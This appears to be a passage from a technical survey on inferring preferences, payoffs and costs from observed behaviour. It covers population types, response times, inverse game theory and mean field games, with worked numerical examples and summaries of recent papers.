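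Repeated choices from the same menu can reveal hidden types, but two choices per person may not be enough. Compare the 75% and 25% population with another in which half the people prefer x by 1.86 and half prefer y by 1.20:

| Share of people who choose x | 75% and 25% | Half and half |
|---|---|---|
| On one occasion | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| On two occasions out of two | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| On three occasions out of three | 29.3% | 33.0% |
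| Average advantage of x | −1.75 | 0.33 |

With two choices per person, the observer can't even tell whether x or y is better on average. A third choice distinguishes the populations. If there are exactly two types, three choices determine both types and their shares, because there are three unknown numbers and three observed ones. Identifying more than two types requires more information.

Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, give general conditions for identifying the types in a population that has a limited number of them. Three periods of data are enough in a simple case where every type faces the same transition probabilities. The recorded circumstances, such as prices, must take at least as many values as there are types, and changes in them must affect the types' choices differently enough. If people's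 earlier choices also affect their later ones, a long run of the same choice could reflect either a lasting taste or a habit. They show that the types can still be identified with at least six periods if each choice depends only on the most recent past and the rule for choosing stays the same over time.

With these results, the observer can recover each type's choice probabilities. To infer rewards from them, the observer still needs a behavioural model and has to account for potential shaping, separately for each type. The mix of people must also stay the same throughout the record.

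### Letting a program find the types

In larger problems, researchers may use a *latent-context model*, in which the reward depends on a hidden variable that a program infers from each person's record. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses such a variable to represent a taxi driver's preferences about trips. One part of the program estimates the variable from a sequence of states and actions, and another part uses the estimate to compute rewards.

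Chen and colleagues found that if they only fit both parts to the data, the program can leave the variable unused and learn the same reward function for everyone. They therefore also train it to have high *mutual information* between the variable and the predicted behaviour. Mutual information measures how much a driver's record reveals about her type. With two equally common types, it is zero if the types behave identically and log 2 ≈ 0.69, its maximum, if every record reveals the type with certainty.

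This makes the program use the variable, but it doesn't guarantee that the types it finds are real. If the records are too short to distinguish two populations, as with the two choices per person above, the program has no basis for choosing between them. The method also places each type in a separate population with its own distribution of drivers, so it leaves out competition for passengers between drivers of different types.

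### What response times add

Many datasets are anonymous or contain only one choice per person. For these datasets, *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording how long each choice takes. People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, so response times give information about preference strength that the choices alone do not.

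They use the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard account of decisions in psychology. While someone compares x and y, a running total of evidence starts at zero and fluctuates randomly. On average it changes at a rate v, the difference in value between x and y. She chooses x if the total reaches an upper boundary b and y if it reaches −b. Ignoring the time, this is softmax choice with a temperature of 1/(2b). With b = 0.5, the temperature is 1, and the model gives:

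| Value of x minus value of y | Probability of choosing x | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 0.10 |
| −10 | 0.005% | 0.05 |

Someone who prefers y by 10 makes nearly the same choices as someone who prefers it by 5, but takes half as long.

Echenique and colleagues turn each response into a number, positive for x and negative for y, whose size depends on how long the choice took. With b = 0.5, the size is 8 for a choice made after 0.05 units of time, 3 after 0.1, and 0.3 after 0.25. They prove that the expected value of this number is exactly v. A single response is a poor estimate of one person's preference, but the errors cancel out over many people, so the average of these numbers gives the average preference however tastes are distributed. In the example with 75% and 25%, it would approach −1.75.

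The weights depend on b, which the analyst usually doesn't know. The analyst can estimate b from the fastest responses, because how rare they are depends mainly on the distance to the boundary. Echenique and colleagues prove that the average is still correct in the limit with this estimate, provided that the strength of preferences is bounded.

In simulations where b was unknown, their method's error kept shrinking as the data grew, while a pooled softmax model's error levelled off. They also used data from an existing experiment in which 98 people made 13,793 choices between a smaller amount of money today and a larger amount later. They estimated each person's preferences separately, averaged the results, and tested how well each method recovered that average from anonymous samples. On a measure where 1 means money and delay have exactly the right relative weights, their method reached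 about 0.998 with 5,000 choices, while the pooled model levelled off at about 0.993 to 0.994.

The improvement is real but small, since the pooled model was already close. The benefit should be greater when a minority has very strong preferences, but the experiment tested only the relative weights of money and delay, not the absolute strength of anyone's preferences.

Response times can also be misleading. If someone needs 0.05 units of time to read the question and another 0.05 to decide, her choice of y counts as −3 instead of −8. Some people are more cautious and wait for more evidence, but the main results assume that everyone has the same b. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems.

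### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Every average in this section assumes that one unit of reward is worth the same to everybody, and even a complete record of every individual's choices can't show whether that is true. For example, the minority might prefer y by 10 with a temperature of 1, or by 1 with a temperature of 0.1. They would make the same choices in both cases, but the average reward would be higher for y by 1.75 in the first case and higher for x by 0.5 in the second.

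Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that averaging utilities requires a way to compare them across people. They cite Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, who showed in 1977 that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about combining preferences depends on treating people's utilities as incomparable. If utilities are comparable, maximising their average becomes a possible rule. Response times seem to allow this comparison because they reveal how strong each preference is.

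But response times show how strongly different people prefer an option only if the random fluctuations in the evidence are equally large for everyone, which the drift-diffusion model assumes. Suppose that for the minority the value difference, the boundary and the fluctuations are all a tenth as large as in the model. Their choices and response times would be the same, but they would prefer y by 1 instead of 10. Response times therefore measure the strength of a preference relative to the noise in that person's decisions. Equal noise across people may be a reasonable assumption, but it cannot be tested with choices and response times.

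An analyst can often predict a population's choices without deciding whose gains matter more. The analyst can work out how each group will respond to a change in its options and add up the results.

Measuring everyone's preferences in money gives a common unit, but a euro may be worth more to some people than to others. Suppose 20% of students have low incomes and would each pay €100 to be told about Pell Grants, while the other 80% have high incomes and would each pay €30 not to be. On average, students would pay €4 to leave the information out. But if an extra euro is worth twice as much to a low-income student as to a high-income one, including the information gives an average gain worth €16 to a high-income student. Whether "twice as much" is correct can't be determined from the students' choices.

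## Recovering payoffs from strategic behaviour

In a game, each person's choices depend on their own rewards and on what the other players do, and those players respond in turn. Game theorists call the rewards *payoffs*, and *inverse game theory* is the study of how to infer them from observed play.

### The parking game

Each morning a driver decides whether to pay for parking, and an inspector decides whether to patrol. Neither knows what the other will do that day. The driver's payoffs are:

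| | Inspector patrols | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Driver pays | a11 | a12 |
| Driver doesn't pay | a21 | a22 |

A long record shows that the inspector patrols on a third of mornings and the driver pays on 80% of them. The usual assumption is that they are in *Nash equilibrium*, which means that each player's policy is a best response to the other's. A driver who sometimes pays and sometimes doesn't can be responding in the best way only if both actions are worth the same to her on average:

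a11/3 + 2a12/3 = a21/3 + 2a22/3, so a11 − a21 = 2(a22 − a12).

The left side is what she gains by paying when there is a patrol, and a22 − a12 is what she gains by not paying when there isn't one. The record fixes only the ratio of these gains. Gains of 2 and 1 fit, and so do 200 and 100. Gains of −2 and −1 also fit, though they would mean that she prefers being fined to paying. Even 0 and 0 fit, because any behaviour is an equilibrium if nobody cares about the outcome.

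The equation doesn't include how often the driver pays. That she pays 80% of the time is evidence about the inspector's payoffs, since he also mixes his actions and must be indifferent between them. If she always paid, the observer would learn even less about her payoffs, only that a11 − a21 is at least 2(a22 − a12). In general, Nash equilibrium implies that any two actions a player uses have equal expected payoffs, and that any action she never uses has an expected payoff no higher than theirs.

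Outside information can supply the scale. If the parking fee is €3 and not paying it is worth €3 to her when there is no patrol, then paying must be worth €6 to her when there is one. The observer can now predict the effect of doubling the fee. Not paying will save her €6 when there is no patrol, and paying will save her only €3 when there is one, so she is indifferent only if the inspector patrols on two thirds of mornings. In the new equilibrium he patrols twice as often, and she still pays on 80% of mornings provided the fee doesn't affect his payoffs.

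### What softmax equilibrium adds

In *softmax equilibrium*, usually called quantal response equilibrium, each player chooses by softmax, given how often the other player takes each action. The driver's 80% is then evidence about her own payoffs. If her temperature is €1, the average advantage of paying must be log(0.8/0.2) = €1.39:

(a11 − a21)/3 − 2(a22 − a12)/3 = 1.39.

This rules out payoffs of zero, but it is still one equation for two unknown gains.

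An observer can learn more from a *zero-sum* game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, because both players' choices then depend on the same payoffs. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) show in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* that if the players have m and n actions, softmax equilibrium gives m + n − 2 linear equations. With ten actions each, that is only 18 equations for 100 payoffs. They therefore assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of known features, and prove that the weights are identifiable if and only if there are as many independent equations as weights.

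Suppose a smuggler takes a northern or a southern route, and a guard patrols one of them. The northern route is worth B more to the smuggler, and being caught costs him C. Each of them goes north 60% of the time, and both have a temperature of 1. Going north raises the smuggler's risk of capture by 20 percentage points, and patrolling the north raises the guard's chance of a capture by the same amount. The two equations are:

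- smuggler: log(0.6/0.4) = B − 0.2C
- guard: log(0.6/0.4) = 0.2C

The guard's equation gives C = 2.03, and the smuggler's then gives B = 0.81. If both players had split their time evenly, the equations would have been 0 = B and 0 = 0 × C. The loss from capture, C, could then be 1 or 100, and no amount of further data from the same equilibrium would determine which.

Liao and colleagues measure how often each player takes each action, put these frequencies into the equations and find the weights that come closest to satisfying them all. They simulated a game with four actions for one player, six for the other and two weights, using between 1,000 and a million observations. The error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations, as their theory predicts. In another game, with six actions each and six weights, the weights were not identifiable because fewer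 than six of the ten equations were independent. With more observations, the estimated weights did not converge to the true ones, but they reproduced the players' behaviour more accurately.

Liao and colleagues also extend the method to games with several steps. The equations then give the value of each pair of actions, including its future consequences, and the observer subtracts the expected future value to find the immediate reward. This requires enough independent equations at the current step and every later one.

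They tested this on a simulated game with four states and six steps. When the sample grew from 10,000 to 100,000, the error in predicted behaviour fell by two thirds, from 0.0071 to 0.0024. The error in the rewards fell only from 2.46 to 1.44, and the last doubling of the data reduced it by just 8%. This gap appeared even though the simulated players followed the assumed model exactly, so a good match to real players' behaviour is weak evidence that the inferred rewards are right.

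### When the temperature is also unknown

These calculations assume that the observer knows the temperature. Without it, the observer can't determine the scale of the payoffs, just as with a single person. If the smuggler and the guard have a temperature of 10 instead of 1, the same choices imply that capture lowers the smuggler's payoff by 20.3 and the northern route raises it by 8.1. The loss from capture is still 2.5 times the gain from the northern route.

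That ratio is reliable only if both players have the same temperature. If the guard's is 2 and the smuggler's is 1, capture lowers the smuggler's payoff by 4.05, the northern route is worth 1.22 more, and the ratio is 3.3.

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, also assume a common temperature, but estimate it together with the weights. To fix the scale, they assume that the observer knows the weights' length, the square root of the sum of their squares. They first solve the equations as if the temperature were 1, then rescale the result to the known length. In the smuggler's game, the first step gives a length of 2.18. If the true length is 1, dividing by 2.18 gives a cost of capture of 0.93, a northern advantage of 0.37 and a temperature of 0.46. They prove that this method determines the weights and the temperature if and only if there are enough independent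 equations and at least one player favours some actions over others.

They tested the method on simulated games with ten actions each, five weights, a true length of 1 and a true temperature of 2. With 10,000 observations, the average errors in the weights were:

| What the method assumed | Error |
|---|---|
| Length 1 (correct), temperature unknown | 0.12 |
| Temperature 2 (correct) | 0.14 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.50 |
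| Temperature 4 | 1.04 |

The two large errors come almost entirely from getting the scale of the weights wrong. Assuming a temperature of 1 halves every weight and assuming a temperature of 4 doubles them, which alone gives errors of 0.5 and 1.

The result in the top row is slightly better, but it doesn't require less information, because the method uses the true length instead of the true temperature. An observer of real people is unlikely to know either. Virk and colleagues also ran the method with assumed lengths from a tenth of the true value to ten times it. The estimated temperature was wrong by the same factor, but the relative sizes of the weights remained accurate. The method can therefore show how players trade one thing off against another, but not how large the payoffs are for them.

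### Estimating the whole set of payoffs

An analyst who doesn't want to assume softmax choice can try to find all the payoffs that fit the observed choices. In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) call this identified set the *feasible payoff set*. Their method counts how often each player takes each action, then returns all the payoffs for which those frequencies form a Nash equilibrium.

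Under exact Nash equilibrium, a very rare action can completely change which payoffs fit the observed behaviour. Suppose the inspector patrols every morning. If the driver always pays, paying must be at least as good for her as not paying, but if she fails to pay even one morning in a million, the two must be exactly equal. No record of realistic length could distinguish these drivers, although very different payoffs fit them. Barbara and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no fixed number of observations is enough for every game.

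The problem becomes solvable if the analyst can assume that players who use an action at all use it at least some minimum share of the time. If the minimum is 1%, the analyst needs about 300 observations for a 95% chance of seeing a given action that a player uses. Estimating the shares takes more observations. The number needed grows with the number of actions and quadruples if the permitted error is halved.

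The other solution is to allow small mistakes by assuming only an *approximate* Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than some tolerance by changing her policy. Suppose payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the tolerance is 0.2, and the driver fails to pay on 5% of mornings although the inspector always patrols. Not paying could then be better for her than paying by at most 0.21. It could also be worse by any amount, because a rare mistake lowers her average payoff only a little. The set of possible payoffs no longer jumps when she makes one mistake, but Barbara and colleagues prove that the number of observations needed in the worst case is inversely proportional to the tolerance. Reducing the tolerance from 0.2 to 0.02 therefore requires ten times as many observations.

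These sample sizes are for locating the edges of the set. More data from the same equilibrium won't narrow it to a single answer.

### When a game has several equilibria

Suppose two colleagues, Ana and Ben, choose independently between two cafés, A and B, and each goes to A on half of the days. Their behaviour is a Nash equilibrium if both want to meet, but also if Ana wants to meet Ben and he wants to avoid her. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) reports that work by Till Freihaut and Giorgia Ramponi shows that the feasible set may not even reveal whether a game is cooperative or competitive.

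If both want to meet, there are two more equilibria, one where they always eat at A and one where they always eat at B. Suppose the observer sees them at A every day. This shows that each of them likes meeting at A at least as much as eating alone at B, but not how much they like meeting at B. An analyst might assume that meeting at B is just as good, and a machine planning with these payoffs could then send them both there. If the food at B makes them ill, this outcome is an equilibrium of the inferred game but terrible for them in the real one.

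According to Barbara and colleagues, Freihaut and Ramponi warned in a 2024 paper that an equilibrium computed from inferred payoffs can perform arbitrarily badly in the true game unless the equilibrium is unique or some further restriction applies.

Having several equilibria can also distort the inference. Suppose 100 pairs of colleagues all want to meet, and half of the pairs always eat at café A and the other half always at café B. Overall, people choose A half the time. An analyst who assumes a single equilibrium in which everybody randomises will conclude that the benefit of meeting over eating alone is the same at both cafés, when it could be ten times as large at A. A record of who ate with whom would prevent this mistake, because the pairs always meet, whereas people choosing independently would meet only half the time.

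Softmax equilibrium is unique in two-player zero-sum games, but not in every game. If meeting is worth 1 to both colleagues, eating alone is worth 0 and their temperature is 0.25, there are three equilibria, in which each goes to A 98%, 50% or 2% of the time. An observer can still write down the equations for the equilibrium the colleagues are in, but can't tell from the payoffs alone which one they will be in after a change.

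### Rewards that are good enough to act on

A player may not need to know another player's exact rewards to decide how to act towards them. Bergerault and colleagues study a *leader* who commits to a policy and a *follower* who responds to it by softmax. For example, rangers choose how often to patrol each area, and a poacher adapts. Their criterion, *strategic identifiability*, requires only that a leader who plans with the follower's inferred reward does almost as well as one who knows the true reward.

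For this goal, differences that don't affect the follower's responses don't matter. If river patrols reduce the poacher's payoff by the same amount whatever he does, they don't change his choices, and the rangers can plan without knowing that amount.

But even this more modest goal can be impossible if the leader never changes policy. Suppose the rangers patrol the river on half of days and the forest on the other half. The poacher knows these shares, but not where the rangers will be on a given day, and the rangers learn only whether he hunted. If he hunts by the river, staying at home is 0.5 better for him than hunting when they patrol the river and 0.5 worse when they patrol the forest. If he hunts in the forest, it is the other way round. With a temperature of 1, he stays at home on the following shares of days:

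| Patrols | River poacher | Forest poacher |
|---|---|---|
| Half river, half forest | 50% | 50% |
| Always river | 62% | 38% |
| Always forest | 38% | 62% |

The top row is the same for both poachers, so the rangers can't learn from it where to patrol, however many years they continue. The proof by Bergerault and colleagues constructs a similar pair of games for any fixed leader policy. At a temperature of 1, no method can guarantee a better than even chance of coming within 7.7 percentage points of the best result in both games.

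This is a worst case, and a single policy is sometimes enough. If the follower's reward is a weighted sum of known features, his responses to one policy can determine all the weights, provided he has at least one more action than there are weights and the equations are independent.

Otherwise, the leader can learn more by changing policy. In the parking game, the driver's response to patrols on a third of mornings gave one equation for two unknown gains. Suppose the inspector announces that he will patrol on a quarter of mornings, and she pays half the time. This gives a11 − a21 = 3(a22 − a12). Combining this with the earlier equation, at a temperature of €1, shows that she gains €12.48 from paying when there is a patrol and €4.16 from not paying when there isn't one. The observer can now predict her response to any patrol rate. For example, she would pay on 98% of mornings if the inspector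 patrolled on half of them.

Bergerault and colleagues automate the choice of policies. After a warm-up with a planned mix, their method repeatedly picks the policy whose response should be most informative, given the current estimate of the follower's rewards. They prove that the leader's expected loss from planning with the estimate shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of rounds after the warm-up, and that no method can achieve a faster rate in the worst case. The warm-up needed for this guarantee can be very long if the follower's rewards are large compared with his temperature, because he then almost never takes some of his actions.

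In simulations of patrols against poachers, the method did about as well as the alternatives or better, even though some of the alternatives learned from records of equilibrium play. The simulated poachers only responded to each policy in turn. A real poacher who knew that the rangers were testing him could mislead them. For example, if he hunts by the river, he could stay at home whenever they concentrate on the forest, to convince them that forest patrols work.

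### Choosing a model of the players

Softmax equilibrium is usually the better starting point for human players. Virk and colleagues cite evidence that it often fits people's behaviour better than Nash equilibrium does. Under softmax equilibrium, each player's choices also reveal something about her own payoffs. Raising the parking fee would help to test this model, because it predicts that the driver will pay less often, whereas exact Nash equilibrium predicts that she will pay as often as before once patrols have adjusted.

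If the analyst has no good reason to think that mistakes follow the softmax pattern, approximate Nash equilibrium is safer, though it gives a range of payoffs instead of a single answer. When one side announces its policy first, as a tax authority might announce its audit rate, the leader-follower model fits better than either. The zero-sum assumption needs its own justification. It would fail if the guard disliked cold northern patrols, since his discomfort doesn't benefit the smuggler.

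All these models assume that players have already adapted to each other. If their shares are still changing, pooling the whole record can give a precise but wrong answer. Barbara and colleagues leave this case to future work, but they cite a 2015 study of search advertising auctions by Denis Nekipelov and colleagues, who assumed only that bidders learn well enough to have *no regret*. This means that over time bidders do about as well as they would have by always taking the single best action.

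Suppose the inspector patrols on 5 of the first 30 mornings and 15 of the next 30, while the driver never pays in the first period and always pays in the second. If she did at least as well as she would have by never paying, then 15 times her gain from paying when there is a patrol must be at least 15 times her gain from not paying when there isn't one. If she also did at least as well as she would have by always paying, then 5 times the gain from paying can be at most 25 times the gain from not paying. Her gain from paying is therefore between one and five times her gain from not paying. An analyst who pooled the 60 mornings, a third of which had patrols, and assumed Nash equilibrium would conclude that her gain from paying was exactly twice her gain from not paying.

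## Recovering costs from very large populations

In the parking game, the driver and the inspector each respond to what the other does. In a city with 100,000 drivers, no single driver noticeably affects the traffic, so each can treat it as given. Mean field games assume a population so large that this is exactly true. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced these models in 2006, as did Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines, working independently.

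In a *mean field equilibrium*, each person's policy is an exact or softmax best response to the crowd, and the crowd is the one that forms when everybody follows that policy. Without the second condition, everyone could choose the same road because they expect it to be empty, even though their choices would fill it.

### Two routes to work

Suppose commuters choose between a bridge and a tunnel. The tunnel never gets crowded. An empty bridge is better than the tunnel by a, but traffic costs each driver on the bridge c times the share x of commuters who use it. If everyone chooses by softmax with a temperature of 1, the equilibrium share solves

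log(x/(1 − x)) = a − cx.

The x on the right is the traffic people respond to, and the x on the left is the traffic their responses produce. With a = 1.005 and c = 1, if everyone expects half the commuters to use the bridge, 62% will use it. If they expect 62%, 59% will, and if they expect 59%, 60% will, at which point expected and actual traffic are equal.

An observer who sees 60% on the bridge learns only that a = 0.405 + 0.6c. Many pairs of values fit, but they give different predictions when the city charges a toll of 1 on the bridge, or when lorries add traffic equal to 20% of the commuters:

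| a | c | Share on the bridge now | With the toll | With the lorries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.405 | 0 | 60% | 35.6% | 60% |
| 1.005 | 1 | 60% | 40.2% | 56.1% |
| 3.405 | 5 | 60% | 48.9% | 48.9% |

The toll has less effect when drivers dislike traffic, because each driver who leaves makes the bridge more attractive to the rest.

For a single softmax chooser, past behaviour was enough to predict the response to a payment of known size. That result doesn't hold for a crowd, because the toll also changes the traffic, and the record doesn't show how drivers respond to any other level of traffic. Following individual drivers for years wouldn't help if the share on the bridge was 60% every day. One change that doesn't affect tastes, such as a change in the toll or the lorries, would give a second equation and determine both numbers.

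### Watching a crowd move

A moving crowd passes through many distributions, so its path might contain the missing information. Lambrecht and Laurière (2026), in *Inverse Problems for Costs and Controls in LQG MFGs*, study this for *linear-quadratic* games. Each person steers their position with some effort, while random noise pushes it about. The costs are quadratic, growing with the square of the effort and of the distance from a target, and include a term that depends on the crowd's average position. Everyone optimises exactly. If the crowd starts as a bell-shaped cloud, it stays one, so its mean (its centre) and covariance (its width and tilt) describe it completely.

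The observer knows how effort and noise move people, and sees the population's mean and covariance over time for several starting distributions. Lambrecht and Laurière prove that different costs can produce exactly the same trajectories. Multiplying every cost by the same number leaves the trajectories unchanged, and so do some other changes to the costs.

Suppose people on a town square can move freely in any direction and want to be near the centre. To keep the example short, ignore the crowd term. These two sets of costs produce the same movement:

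| | Effort, east–west | Effort, north–south | Distance, east–west | Distance, north–south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Second set | 1 | 10 | 1 | 40 |

People only ever trade north–south effort against north–south distance, so the observer learns the ratio of these two costs, which is 4 under both sets of costs. If the town then fences off everything except a diagonal path, each step takes effort in both directions and changes both distances, so the ratio becomes 5/2 under the first set and 41/11 under the second. Long before the end of the game, people return to the centre at a rate equal to the square root of this ratio, which is 1.58 under the first set and 1.93 under the second.

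The observer can still learn a lot about behaviour on the open square. Each person's control has two parts. The first is a correction that depends on her own position and is the same however the crowd is initially distributed. The second is a push that depends on where the centre of the crowd is heading.

Changes in the cloud's shape reveal only part of the correction. In two dimensions, the correction consists of four numbers at each moment, but the covariance has only three: the east–west spread, the north–south spread and the tilt. People could therefore circulate along the cloud's contours undetected, because this movement doesn't change its shape. A second cloud with a different shape has different contours, so the same circulation would visibly turn or stretch it.

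Lambrecht and Laurière turn this into a rank condition. In n dimensions, the equations from all the observed clouds must include n² independent ones at every moment. If they do, the observer can work out the correction, then use the observed movement of each cloud's centre to find the push for that cloud.

For a new starting cloud, the observer knows the correction but not the push, because the centre's future path is unknown. To predict that path, the observer must know how people respond to the average position of the others. Lambrecht and Laurière show that the observer can learn this response from n clouds whose centres start in independent directions, provided the clouds also meet the rank condition and the correction varies enough over time. The observer can then predict behaviour from any starting cloud, but still can't determine the costs uniquely.

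To produce one complete set of costs, they use a *semidefinite programme*, an optimisation over matrices in which certain matrices may not take negative values in any direction. The programme finds the smallest matrix of effort costs that reproduces all the relative costs the observer has recovered, keeps the other costs from being negative and makes effort cost at least some minimum in every direction. There is always exactly one such matrix, but the rule of choosing the smallest makes it unique, not the data. On the town square, with a minimum of 1, the programme would give effort costs of 1 and 1, even if the true ones were 1 and 10.

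Lambrecht and Laurière tested the method on 100 simulated games in two dimensions, with random costs and two starting clouds. The recovered costs reproduced the trajectories with median errors typically below 1%, but the error in the effort costs was much larger, as the theory predicts. Although the simulated trajectories contained no sampling error, the direct formulas were unstable because they use second derivatives of the correction, so the researchers had to fit the equations to whole trajectories instead. This problem is worse with real people, because an observer would have to estimate how fast a covariance is changing from a limited sample. The researchers leave noisy data to future work.

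### What the uniqueness theorems require

Much richer data can determine costs uniquely. *Inverse Problems for Mean Field Games* (Liu, Mou and Zhang, 2022) considers people who move through a region and incur a *running cost* at every moment, which depends on where they are and how crowded that place is. At the end they incur a *terminal cost* of the same kind. The observer knows the total cost that a person can expect from each starting place, for every starting distribution in a large class, and doesn't need to see anyone move. Apart from the sign, this expected cost is the value function that behaviour alone does not determine.

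They prove that these totals determine the terminal cost if the observer knows the running cost. If the running cost doesn't change over time, the totals determine both costs.

The proof starts from an almost empty region. Adding a few people in different patterns changes the totals slightly, and these changes show how fast the costs begin to rise with crowding in each place. Combining two patterns shows how that rate changes, and so on. Liu, Mou and Zhang assume that costs are *analytic* in the density, so all these rates together, measured at zero density, determine the cost at every density. This assumption excludes some plausible costs. If traffic flows freely until a road is half full and then slows down, the totals for a nearly empty road would not reveal the slowdown.

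The theorems also require that an empty place costs nothing. Without this requirement, a running cost of 1 an hour for eight hours and a single cost of 8 at the end would give the same totals. Liu, Mou and Zhang also construct two different running costs that don't depend on crowding and that both total zero from every starting place.

For people, this is a strong assumption, because it rules out preferring one place to another for reasons unrelated to the crowd. If we assumed the same about the bridge and the tunnel, a would have to be zero. The observer would then need c = −0.68 to explain why 60% use the bridge, and would conclude that drivers like traffic.

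Real populations also contain different groups. The book *Inverse Problems for Mean Field Games* (Liu, Lo and Zhang, 2025), which has the same title as the earlier paper, extends the approach to several interacting populations. Its results use boundary data, meaning some or all of the value functions and densities at the edges of the region and at the start and end of the game.

Ordinary records of choices become less informative as the number of groups grows. Suppose half the commuters use the bridge 80% of the time and the other half use it 40% of the time, which again makes 60% overall. Even if the observer knows who belongs to which group, each group has its own a and c, so there are two equations for four unknowns. There are even more unknowns if people also care who else is on the bridge, for example if cyclists mind lorries more than they mind other cyclists.

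It is hard to think of human data that would meet these theorems' requirements. Liu, Mou and Zhang give the example of customers who know a product's price but not what it cost to make. But a market price is a single number, and the theorems require a total for every starting place under many starting distributions. House prices might show how much people value living in each part of a city, much as farmland prices did for landowners, but a city has only one distribution of people at a time, and nobody can restart it from another.

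Traffic data come closer, since a navigation company can measure journey times from every district on days with very different traffic. But journey times are total costs only if drivers care about nothing except time, and how much they care about other things is part of what the observer wants to learn.

### Mistaking a crowd for a planner

Jiachen Yang and colleagues (2018) proposed treating the whole population as a single decision-maker, so that ordinary IRL can be applied. The state is the distribution of people, the action is the policy they all follow, and the reward is their average reward. *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that this works only if people are fully cooperative. Someone who maximises the average reward considers her effect on others, which each person ignores in an equilibrium.

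A classic example from the economist Arthur Pigou shows how large the error can be. Drivers choose between a wide road that always costs 1 and a narrow road that costs bx, where x is the share of drivers on it. Suppose b is 1. As long as anyone uses the wide road, the narrow one costs less than 1, so drivers switch to it. In the only equilibrium, everyone takes the narrow road, at a cost of 1 each.

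The average cost is (1 − x) + bx². A planner who wanted to minimise it would choose x = 1/(2b), or x = 1 if 1/(2b) is more than 1. With b = 1, the planner would send half the drivers each way, and the average cost would fall to 0.75.

Now suppose an observer doesn't know b and sees everyone on the narrow road. If the observer assumes an equilibrium, b can be anything up to 1, which includes the true value. If the observer assumes that the drivers are cooperating, b can be at most 1/2. Under this second assumption, the observer would underestimate the narrow road's cost by at least half and conclude that the traffic can't be improved. In fact, a toll of 0.5 on the narrow road would produce the planner's solution.

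Pigou's roads are also a counterexample to Chen and colleagues' remark that an equilibrium is the social optimum whenever it is the only equilibrium. Here the only equilibrium has a cost of 1, and the optimum has a cost of 0.75. The optimum isn't an equilibrium, because drivers on the wide road could reduce their cost from 1 to 0.5 by switching to the narrow one. The mistake doesn't weaken the paper's main argument, but the example shows that treating a crowd as a planner can fail even in games with a single equilibrium.

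Chen and colleagues instead propose holding the observed crowd fixed and searching for a reward under which each person's policy is a best response to that crowd. They prove that, with unlimited data, the true reward is among the solutions. This guarantee is weak because a constant reward is also a solution.

They compared the two methods on five simulated games with 100 agents and 50 steps. One game models firms that invest in product quality. At each step, a firm earns 0.03 per point of its own quality, loses 0.2 per point of average quality in the market, and pays 0.2 if it invests. When many steps remain, investing is profitable for each firm because its own investment hardly changes the average. But a planner maximizing the firms' total earnings would forbid it, since raising every firm's quality by one point earns each firm 0.03 and loses it 0.2. An analyst who assumed a planner was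 choosing for the firms would have to conclude, wrongly, that quality benefits them as a group.

To test the inferred rewards, Chen and colleagues changed the transition probabilities and computed a planner's policy for each reward. The table shows how far each policy was from the one based on the true reward, averaged over ten runs, so lower numbers are better.

| Game | Are the agents cooperative? | Individual method | Planner method |
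|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in quality | No | 0.31 | 1.13 |
| Spread of malware | No | 0.41 | 1.47 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | No | 7.09 | 7.55 |
| Spread of a virus | Yes | 1.54 | 1.89 |
| Left or right | Yes | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The individual method did much better on the first two games. In the malware game, the true reward gave a return of −18.1, compared with −18.5 for the individual method and −19.2 for the planner method. In rock-paper-scissors, the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. In the two cooperative games, the planner method earned slightly higher returns, though its policies were slightly further from the correct ones.

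These numbers measure how useful the rewards are to a planner, not how well the rewards predict what a selfish crowd would do under the new conditions. Chen and colleagues chose this comparison because a mean field game can have several equilibria, as Ana and Ben's choice of café did. Liu, Lo and Zhang describe the usual condition that prevents this, which is roughly that people prefer to spread out.

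### Separating altruism from cost

Most people are probably neither wholly selfish nor wholly cooperative. Suppose each driver on Pigou's roads gives a weight θ to the delay she causes others, where 0 is selfish and 1 is fully cooperative. An extra driver on the narrow road has a delay of bx and adds another bx in total to the other drivers' delays, so she compares the wide road's delay of 1 with (1 + θ)bx.

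If half the drivers take each road, then (1 + θ)b = 2. Both selfish drivers with b = 2 and fully cooperative drivers with b = 1 fit this observation. The two populations would also respond the same way to any toll and to any proportional change in the capacity of the narrow road. But a toll could reduce the selfish drivers' average travel cost from 1 to as little as 0.875, while the cooperative drivers' average is already as low as possible. An observer can't tell the two populations apart from their choices alone and needs to measure b separately, for example with a stopwatch if time is the only cost.

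Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi (2026), in *Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level*, recover both altruism and a private cost by assuming the observer knows the other costs. In their model, people work to draw wealth from a shared resource, such as a fishery. A regulator sets one charge that depends on each person's own state and another that depends on the population's average. The regulator doesn't know how costly people find the work, or how much they consider their collective effect on the average.

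In equilibrium, a person's effort at any moment is a linear function of her own state. The slope depends on the labour cost but not on altruism. The intercept is zero for selfish people, because they treat the average as fixed. With the paper's simulation settings, the slope halfway through the game is −0.59 if the labour cost is 1 and −0.31 if it is 2. The intercept is about −0.02 for people with a labour cost of 1 and an altruism of 0.1. The regulator can therefore use the slope to find the labour cost and then the intercept to find altruism.

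The method fails if the average starts at zero. The average then stays at zero however altruistic people are, so altruism has no observable effect on their behaviour.

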